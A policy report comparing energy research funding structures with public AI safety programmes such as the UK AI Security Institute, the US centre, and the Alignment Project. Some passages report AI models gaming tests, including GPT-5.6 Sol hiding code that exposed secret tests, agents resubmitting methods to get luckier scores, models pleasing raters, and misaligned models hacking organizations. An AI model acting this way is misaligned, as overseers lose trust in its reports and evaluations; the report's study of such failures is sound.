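There is reasonable evidence that ARPA-E does well by some measures, though much of it comes from one researcher, who also did the statistical analysis for the National Academies. None of this evidence compares ARPA-E with a hub. The department did not review the two together in 2017. In March of that year, the Basic Energy Sciences Advisory Committee (2017) forwarded a panel's report on how the department managed the hubs and EFRCs, and three months later the National Academies published its findings on ARPA-E. The National Academies' 2026 study of ARPA-E also leaves out the hubs.

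### Why is a direct comparison so hard?

ARPA-E and the hubs attract and choose different people. ARPA-E's directors look for a specific risky idea, often from a small company, while the hub competitions asked for a large team that could work on a topic the Secretary had already picked. If ARPA-E's projects get more patents, this may be because inventors apply there.

ARPA-E and the hubs also have different goals. A patent is a good result for an ARPA-E start-up, but CASL's main product was software, and the later battery and solar-fuel hubs exist to do basic science. Counting patents would favour ARPA-E, and counting papers would probably favour the hubs. Technology in use seems the fairest measure, but even that depends on what a company or a regulator does after the award ends.

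The results also take decades to appear. The National Academies gave the example of magnetic disks, which seemed about to overtake print around 1970 in the amount of information stored per dollar, but improved slowly for 15 years and did not pass it until the mid-1990s. A reviewer in 1985 would have called the technology a disappointment. Arati Prabhakar, then the director of DARPA, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency that seeks such large changes.

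Batteries offer the best chance of a fair test. In 2010 ARPA-E started one programme on batteries for electric cars and another on storage for the grid, the same two uses that the first battery hub took on about two years later. The agency and the hub worked for the same department, and both had to compete with falling lithium-ion prices. A researcher could follow the people, patents and companies from each for twenty years and compare what they produced per dollar. The hub started later and ruled out different chemistries, but this would still be a much closer comparison than one between whole programmes.

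### A new portfolio in the same department

The department now runs its own large portfolio under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. In July 2026 it announced 278 small Phase I awards, of which 168 went to universities, 87 to national laboratories, 19 to companies and four to nonprofit organizations (UW–Madison, 2026). UW–Madison's five awards are worth between $500,000 and $750,000 each, last nine months, and support projects such as better control of fusion experiments and faster recovery of copper from difficult deposits. If all 278 awards are about this size, the first phase costs between $139 million and $209 million.

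On 8 October the department announced 12 larger Phase II awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. Universities lead seven of these projects, national laboratories lead four, and a fusion company leads one. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists six more Phase I projects. Two earlier Phase II awards, from the electricity and nuclear energy offices, bring the Phase II total to 14, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

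The department followed small awards with a few large ones, which resembles the strategy that Nelson recommended. But it made the large awards less than three months after the small ones, which funded nine-month projects, so it can't have chosen the October winners on finished Phase I results. Its under secretary for science, Darío Gil, said that the Phase II teams "have already demonstrated what is possible", which suggests they had done earlier work elsewhere.

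The larger projects also have different goals. One will simulate a fusion machine, another will map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and a third will design enzymes. A better enzyme wouldn't make up for a failed fusion simulation. Spreading money over many subjects makes it likely that something will succeed, but it doesn't raise the chance of solving any particular problem, which is what Nelson's parallel prototypes were meant to do.

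At least one of the 12 looks more like a small hub. Berkeley Lab will lead a project to build a shared AI platform for designing and running particle accelerators at several national laboratories. Its members have to agree on one system that works with all their machines, so funding competing versions at each laboratory would defeat the purpose.

The Phase I projects should finish around the spring of 2027. A researcher at UW–Madison hopes his team's results will help it apply for Phase II. If the department waits for such results before making its next large awards, it can use the cheap first phase to decide where that money should go.

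## How is public AI safety research organized now?

Governments pay for AI safety research mainly through institutes whose own staff test models and through small grants to outside researchers. None of the main programmes combines a budget the size of a hub's, a single named problem and a team from many institutions. Britain has the best-funded institute, at about £66 million a year. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, gives its equivalent $10 million, less than half of what the Energy Department offered each of its first hubs in a single year.

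### Four kinds of work

The first kind is testing models for dangerous abilities. Evaluators ask a model to break into a practice computer network, for example, and compare its results with those of skilled people. They often switch off the company's safeguards to learn what the model could do if someone got around them. Such a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, since a better prompt might bring the ability out.

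A second group of researchers works on training. Companies shape a model's behavior partly by having people or other models rate its answers, then adjusting it towards the answers that score well. A model can learn from this to give answers that raters like instead of doing the job properly. Getting a model to do what its developers intend is called alignment, and much of the research is on ways to check answers that people can't easily judge for themselves.

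Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. A language model computes with billions of numbers set during training, and no programmer wrote out its reasoning. The researchers look for patterns in its calculations that match something recognizable, such as a city or a false statement, then alter a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

The fourth kind of work aims at mathematical guarantees. Researchers describe the system's surroundings, state exactly what must never happen, and look for a proof that a simple program can check. The value of the proof depends on how accurate the description is. Describing a warehouse for a robot is manageable, but nobody knows how to describe everything that could follow from a chatbot's conversation with the public.

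### Britain's in-house laboratory

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests leading models before their release, advises officials, does its own research and gives grants. By the spring of 2026 it had tested more than 30 models and had over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science and technology department that then housed it. The institute maintains Inspect, an open-source program for testing models.

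The government gave the institute £240 million in the June 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The figure of £66 million a year comes from an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, but fits other reports. That is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, or roughly three times the yearly budget of an early hub. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, without stating how many years the money would cover.

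In some ways the institute is more like Bell Labs than the hubs were. It employs its own scientists, and they answer to one director who does not have to coordinate a dozen partner institutions. But it has no single problem to solve by a set date, and it does not compete with rival teams for its next term.

The institute's position in government is less settled than its budget. In the summer of 2026, the government abolished DSIT and divided its responsibilities among other departments, and the AI minister moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. In September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had still not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested almost two months earlier, in July.

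The October package included two other bodies with narrower jobs. A £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats, and a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The biosecurity lab resembles a hub in its budget and, roughly, in having an assigned problem, but it will mostly use AI as a tool rather than study how to make AI safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public funding. The companies set the price of the credits, so the cost to them may be much lower.

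### Small grants and an ARPA-style programme

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The fund had just over £15 million when it was announced in July 2025 (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The average grant was therefore about £450,000, far less than an EFRC gets in one year. The project's other funders include Canada's and Australia's safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies.

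The AI Security Institute's grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and come with computing credits and advice from its own alignment researchers, according to *The Alignment Project*. Private investors may also back projects with commercial promise. The fund looks like an ARPA-E portfolio because it supports many separate projects, and its advisers do part of a programme director's job. But its published terms don't include go/no-go milestones like ARPA-E's.

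In February the government expected a second round. The institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it plans other academic grants. Researchers who hired staff with a first grant can't count on a second, a problem the EFRCs' regular competitions partly avoid.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's version of ARPA. Its total budget rose to £1 billion in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million and the mathematician David Dalrymple as programme director. The plan was to build tools for describing a system's surroundings, use AI to produce proofs about what a system will do, and try the method on practical tasks such as running an electricity grid. This is the closest match to ARPA-E in AI safety, because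 one technical expert framed the problem and chose separate teams to work on it. Unlike in a typical ARPA-E portfolio, the parts depend on each other. The proofs are of little use if the descriptions are wrong, so the director also has to do some of the coordinating that a hub director does.

Britain's nearest equivalent to a pair of hubs is in fundamental AI research, not safety. Its main research funder, UKRI, is backing two new laboratories with up to £60 million in total. Each gets about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. The UK government's original call was for one laboratory, with up to £40 million over six years plus computing time. UKRI is thus holding back almost three quarters of the money until it sees early results, which the Energy Department did not do with its hubs.

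### The American centre

The US body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 the President ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order.

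Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Without the loan, the British institute's funding is about eight times the centre's.

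The centre has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But AI companies have no legal duty to let it test their models or to act on what it finds. Transformer points out that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities but the American centre with none. That may understate the centre's work, since it could report vulnerabilities privately.

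Politics has also disrupted the centre. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the President could bring it more money. The former officials spoke anonymously, but the missing leader and the halt in publishing are undisputed.

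The centre costs about as much as two or three EFRCs, but it works more like a very small version of the British institute. The closest counterparts to the EFRCs are the AI research institutes of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research at universities. Each institute typically gets about $20 million over five years for a team from several institutions, or $4 million a year, the same as an average EFRC. Most work on uses of AI in areas such as farming or education, but one that opened in 2023, led by the University of Maryland, studies trustworthy AI. NSF has also made smaller grants for safety research, including about $11 million in 2023 that it funded jointly with philanthropists. The largest new sum is for using AI in science rather than for safety research. The government pledged $5 billion for this in July 2026, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges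 $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

### Canada, the European Union and the overall pattern

Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute is a small government office, and part of its research runs through CIFAR, a research charity that awards grants to university scientists. The institute and CIFAR also help fund Britain's Alignment Project.

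The European Commission's AI Office is primarily a regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act and can evaluate the most capable models. The Commission funds research separately, mostly through Horizon Europe grants to groups of universities and companies. These groups resemble EFRCs in membership, but funding for safety research is spread across many calls for proposals, so it is hard to say how much the EU spends on it.

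| Programme | Money | Term | Nearest energy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, before the new £120 million | Continuing | A hub's management without its single target |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | One round so far | ARPA-E's many projects, without published milestones |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million at launch | Several years from 2024 | ARPA-E |
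| US centre | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Yearly appropriations | None; a small testing office |
| NSF AI institutes | About $20 million each | 5 years | EFRC |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | 5 years | An office with a grant programme |

### Proposals for something larger

Planners most often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory funded jointly by its member states, as a comparison. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for a "CERN for AI" in the *New York Times* in 2017. He thought university groups were too small and companies too focused on their own products to solve the hardest problems. In 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes data for training AI, petitioned for a public facility with about 100,000 specialized chips. It argued that outsiders could make AI safer only if they could build and inspect large models themselves.

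Neither plan was mainly about safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, came closer, proposing four bodies that included an "AI Safety Project". They reasoned that companies will probably do too little safety research because its benefits go to everyone, and that independent researchers lack the computing power and the access to advanced models. They also saw two serious problems. The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and companies might refuse to share their models for fear of leaks. They did not propose a budget.

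In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European laboratory for trustworthy AI would need roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, mostly because of the cost of computing. That is more than a hundred times what the Energy Department offered any hub over five years. No CERN for AI safety has opened, though the European Commission has compared other AI projects to CERN. In February 2025 it announced €20 billion for large computing centres, and later that year it started a €107 million pilot to bring researchers and computing together for AI in science.

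Proposals for a national laboratory have had more effect. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond argued in *Politico* for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", which would bring the companies' best researchers together under government leadership. A month later the Tony Blair Institute proposed that Britain set up a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test AI. Britain already had a £100 million task force on advanced AI, which became its safety institute that November. The institute was much like the proposed laboratory, but because the task force came first, the proposal can't have been the only cause.

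The US debate is about enlarging the existing centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill that would write the centre into law, and the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte believes the centre needs closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying it was too early to know the exact need, but Transformer's sources attribute the withdrawal to a rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

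The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed sending it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers, experience with national security and agreements with AI companies. Transformer expects no such move soon. A Senate bill from February 2026 would instead create AI testbeds for the department's laboratories, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

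Focused research organizations are a smaller alternative. Adam Marblestone and colleagues described them in *Nature* in 2022 as nonprofit start-ups with a full-time team, one technical goal and a limited life. They typically need tens of millions of dollars over about five years. They are meant to take on projects that are too large for a university group and too unprofitable for a company. Like a hub, each has one director and works on one problem, but all its staff work for the same employer.

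The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed one in 2025 that would spend $100 million using AI to rewrite vulnerable open-source software in safer programming languages. The project would protect against AI-assisted hacking rather than make models behave better. Private donors have moved faster than governments here. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI methods, started the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million from donors to build AI that predicts and explains without pursuing its own goals.

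### How public spending compares with private

Britain's £240 million is the most reliable large figure because it is an official allocation. The American appropriation is equally reliable. Adding national figures together would be misleading because the British institute's total includes testing, research and grants, and some of the Alignment Project's money came from companies whose models the institute tests.

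Philanthropic funders are smaller but act quickly. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call in early 2025, four times the American centre's yearly appropriation. The $40 million was a planned total, and grantees often spend grants over several years. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports on the centre.)

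Nobody has a reliable total for what companies spend on AI safety research. They don't report safety as a separate cost, and such a cost would be hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count that work as safety research or as product development. Companies' promises are even weaker evidence of what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control future AI that is smarter than humans. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

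## Which AI safety problems suit a hub, and which suit a portfolio?

Shared testing of AI models is the safety research that best suits a hub. Long-shot theory suits a portfolio of small grants, and research on what happens inside models suits several mid-sized centres. These matches depend partly on features that mattered in the energy cases, such as a target that people can check and a user ready to adopt the result. They also depend on the pace of the field, because AI changes much faster than batteries or reactors.

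### Can anyone check the target?

CASL's staff could compare their predictions with measurements from a working reactor, but nobody could check the buildings hub's national target before its money ran out. Some safety problems resemble CASL's because researchers have public benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a scoring rule, for failures such as lying under pressure or obeying a disguised harmful request. Other problems have no agreed test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) counts getting a model to reveal what it knows among the tasks that people find hard to supervise.

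AI benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's narrow set of hacking tests has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six on every attempt, so the tests can't measure the full extent of its ability. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has the same problem. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's estimate of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could handle ranged from 5 to 66 hours. With a range that wide, a funder couldn't reliably tell whether a project had missed a milestone and should be closed.

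Unlike batteries, AI models can also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same setup, and METR's result depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. A safety centre therefore needs staff dedicated to attacking its own tests.

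### Do the parts have to fit together?

Fixing one fault in a model can make another worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when a prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. This training can entrench bad tendencies the model already has. Two teams with separate targets could each succeed and together make the model worse, much as a good catalyst can spoil a solar-fuel device.

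This argument for a hub is weaker for public research, because the companies that train the leading models do most of the work of fitting the methods together. A public team can give a company a method for preventing one fault and leave the company to find out whether it conflicts with everything else. The argument is stronger for a body that has to judge a whole model, because good tests for hacking are not enough if nobody has tested whether the model deceives its users.

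### Who can afford the equipment?

Advanced AI research is becoming expensive in a new way. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000. An EFRC with 18 senior researchers who worked like this would need $10.8 million a year for AI use alone, and the average award is about $4 million. (OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and its staff are unusually heavy users, so this is closer to an upper bound for most academics today. But the median had risen 62 percent in a single month.)

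Computing power doesn't require a hub, though, because a public computing centre could serve outside researchers as the Energy Department's x-ray sources do. Access to unreleased models is harder to share. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API. A company may give such access to two or three organizations it trusts, but it is unlikely to give it to forty university groups.

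### Will companies use the results and let researchers publish them?

Testing tools already have users. METR replaced its own testing software with the British institute's Inspect. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed the severe misalignment behind its models' hacking incidents, and it has since added tests for those behaviours. Companies adopt this kind of work readily because better tests are little burden to them. They are probably less likely to adopt a safety method that makes a model slower or less useful.

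Publication is a bigger problem for AI safety research than it was for the energy hubs, which usually filed a patent and then published. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may be right about the danger, but a centre that relied on papers and peer review, like an EFRC, would have trouble working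 under such terms.

METR's arrangements also show how independent a tester can remain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had more freedom in the longer investigation, where it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A public centre should insist on at least the same right to disclose, and write it into the award before anyone signs an agreement with a company.

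### A five-year term in a fast field

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. In January, METR (2026) updated its estimates of how fast this horizon doubles. The British institute also estimates how fast the horizon doubles for hacking tasks, but at an 80 percent success rate. The table shows what each doubling time would mean if it held.

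| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | About 630 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | About 16,000 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | About 1.6 million times |
| AISI hacking tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | About 180 times |
| AISI hacking tasks, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | About 7,000 times |

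The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast. At the fastest rate, a horizon of five hours would grow to more than 4,000 years of full-time work, which nobody should plan on. But growth has already been striking, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later. A hub that opened when GPT-4 was released would have been about halfway through its first term when Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

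*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that charts of AI progress mislead people about real work because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress. OpenAI's figures partly support him. In October, by the company's estimate, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is fast progress, but the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

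The opposite worry is that progress will speed up further. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. If that extrapolation is even roughly right, a five-year plan is nearly useless, but a hub has time to do careful work if Naam is right. A funder can't yet tell who is right, so it needs terms that would be tolerable either way.

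The best way to do this is probably to commit to researchers for several years but to particular problems for much less time. A centre could have four or five years of salaries and computing, with outside reviewers checking every six months whether its tests and targets are still meaningful. At a 4.7-month doubling time, the length of task a model can handle grows about 2.4 times between such reviews. It would grow about 34 times in two years, which is how long the buildings hub took to act on its bad review. Reviews more often than every six months would take up too much of the researchers' time. Theorists need fewer reviews, since a proof about all learning systems remains valid when a company releases a new model.

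### What happens when AI does the research?

An August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence so far on whether safety research can speed up along with model development. They had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known faults, including flattery, deception and leaking private information, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each fault, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked as follows:

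1. Four agents surveyed the existing research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
3. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
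5. An evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks and threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
6. The score went to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents could read.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any of them fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

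The agents found methods that worked on all ten faults. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the people, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a human researcher cost $150.

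The contest was unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test and revise about 150 methods per fault, while each person submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had a bolder title than the paper, which dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterized failures.

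In a further test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and, in about 60 hours, brought its score on an audit of all ten faults to 65 percent. The released model scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. Only a company could have run this experiment, because outsiders don't have unfinished versions of leading models.

When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the share of the gap that the agents closed on flattery fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. This was a single run, but it fits the argument that separate teams waste effort when they don't share failures. The agents also tended to converge. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from the best-known earlier research. A portfolio of forty projects that all get their ideas from the same AI may therefore test far fewer than forty independent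 approaches.

People may no longer be the scarce input for problems with good benchmarks, where ideas are already easy to come by. Testing those ideas also took little computing, since training 1,601 methods for half an hour each takes about 800 hours on one chip, or a little over a month. But Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each trial took 48 hours, the same number would occupy one chip for almost nine years. Computing power would then become a serious limit, and a public funder would have to buy a lot of it.

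Checking results is the tighter limit where no benchmark exists. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could fail even without AI sabotage. Much of the work depends on judgment that people find hard to supervise, so agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, and did not try hard to hide it. Teams of agents may need closer supervision than single agents, because Anthropic researchers found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned.

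People also still have to build the tests. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers work that depends more on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A public programme that spends most of its money on generating ideas may soon be paying for what agents supply at $4 an hour. It would do better to fund test design, replication and expert time.

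### The case for one central hub

A single institution can negotiate with each company once, keep secrets properly and buy computing for everyone. Its director can drop a line of work as soon as a new model makes it pointless, a kind of decision Chu admired at Bell Labs. The institution can also take responsibility for a complete assessment of a model, so that officials don't have to assemble one from dozens of papers. Britain's institute has shown that a government can hire good technical staff for this work.

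A central hub could make a mistake that no one outside it could detect. JCESR's decision to exclude lithium-ion batteries bound all its teams, but everyone could at least see lithium-ion prices falling. An error in a safety method might stay hidden until a model caused harm. A single hub is also easy to silence, as the halt in publishing at the American testing centre showed.

A hub could run rival teams internally and pay outsiders to challenge its results. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but it would work less well against pressure from above, or if the outsiders depended on the hub for both money and access to models.

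### The case for several renewable centres

Safety researchers need independent checks on each other's claims, and several centres can supply them. If one centre says it can detect deception, a second can try the method on another model. A funder could also change topics at each competition, as the Energy Department does with the EFRCs. Longer awards also give students and junior researchers time to learn the work.

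But centres the size of an EFRC may be too small and too slow. They couldn't afford OpenAI's level of agent use, and a four-year award would outlast many of the problems it began with. Without a common test, they would also be as hard to compare with one another as the EFRCs are.

The funder can fix most of this in the terms of the award. It can provide shared computing, give all the centres the same set of problems to report on, and review topics twice a year without changing salaries. Access to unreleased models would remain a weakness, and a testing body would have to obtain it for the centres.

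### The case for an ARPA-style portfolio

Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, and early tests of most ideas are cheap. Nelson recommended parallel projects under these conditions. A programme director can move money in months, which is closer to the pace of the field than any renewal panel can manage. AI agents strengthen the case for parallel projects by making each attempt cheaper, so a small team could try a hundred versions of a good idea before its first milestone.

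But go/no-go milestones require measurable progress, and the most important safety problems may be the hardest to measure. Directors under pressure to show progress would drift towards faults that already have benchmarks. AI agents can now work on those faults by themselves, and companies have their own reasons to fix them.

A good director can set milestones that test an idea without requiring a better score. For example, the director could make a team state in advance what result would prove it wrong, then run that experiment within a year. The director can also choose teams that disagree about how AI works, which reduces the risk that all the projects fail for the same reason. This takes a director with very good judgment, and there are few candidates.

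### Testing, model internals and theory

| | Shared testing | Research on model internals | Long-shot theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable target | Yes, but tests wear out | Partly | Rarely |
| Parts that must fit | Many | Some | Few |
| Costly equipment | Computing and early access to models | Computing and models' internal numbers | Almost none |
| Ready user | Companies and governments | Some companies | None yet |
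| Publication | Methods yes, test questions no | Easy with open models | Easy |

**Shared testing** suits a hub because everyone needs the same expensive things and no small team has much reason to pay for them. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or $480,000 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid, and a hub might need a new set within a year or two. Common software matters too, because when METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old software and with Inspect, two of them scored significantly higher on the old software.

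The testing hub should still have a competitor. The British institute calculated that METR's data implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. The agreement is reassuring because the two organizations worked separately and used different tasks. Countries could provide this competition for each other, and the British institute agreed in May to share its findings with its Australian counterpart.

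**Research on model internals** requires more access than testers usually get, because researchers have to read and change the numbers inside the model. Companies guard those numbers closely, but researchers can find plenty to study in open models. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, fixed some jailbreaks partly by editing the internal pattern behind a model's refusals. The fixes also carried over to larger models. That is mildly encouraging for research on small models, although nobody has shown that explanations carry over as well as fixes do.

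Interpretability research is best suited to several mid-sized centres because an explanation of a model's behaviour can be persuasive and wrong. A funder could compare the centres by planting a fault in an open model and asking each team to find it by examining the model's internals. That would give the field test problems similar to CASL's. A single hub would not allow this comparison, and three-year projects would make it hard to keep the engineers who maintain the tools.

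**Long-shot theory** is cheap, and one success could matter a great deal. At $150 an hour, a full-time theorist costs about $300,000 a year, so the $120 million that an early energy hub received would pay for 400 years of one theorist's work. Theorists need time and colleagues who will find the errors in their arguments. A hub would add little beyond regular meetings, and its director would be tempted to steer everyone towards a favourite idea.

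Standard ARPA milestones don't fit either, and AI can't yet judge the work, since METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Small grants lasting three or four years would be better, with panels that ask for a precise claim, then a proof or a counterexample. The funder should expect most of these grants to fail and be as willing to pay for a clear disproof as for a proof.

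### Where the comparison with energy breaks down

Energy hubs were trying to develop a product and usually to beat a set price, so everyone could see when JCESR missed its target. AI safety research often has neither kind of target. A company can sell a model without knowing whether it would deceive its users in a rare situation, and the customer can't tell either.

A safety method can also seem to work because nothing bad has happened yet. Anthropic's audits before release looked adequate until its models broke into real organizations. The energy centres are therefore a better guide to funding, terms and management than to deciding when the work is done.

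CASL comes closest to a solution because its customers answer to a regulator, so they have reason to care about the quality of a simulation. Governments could create similar demand by requiring developers to pass independent tests before they release a model. Without such a rule, even an excellent safety centre would depend on companies adopting its results voluntarily.
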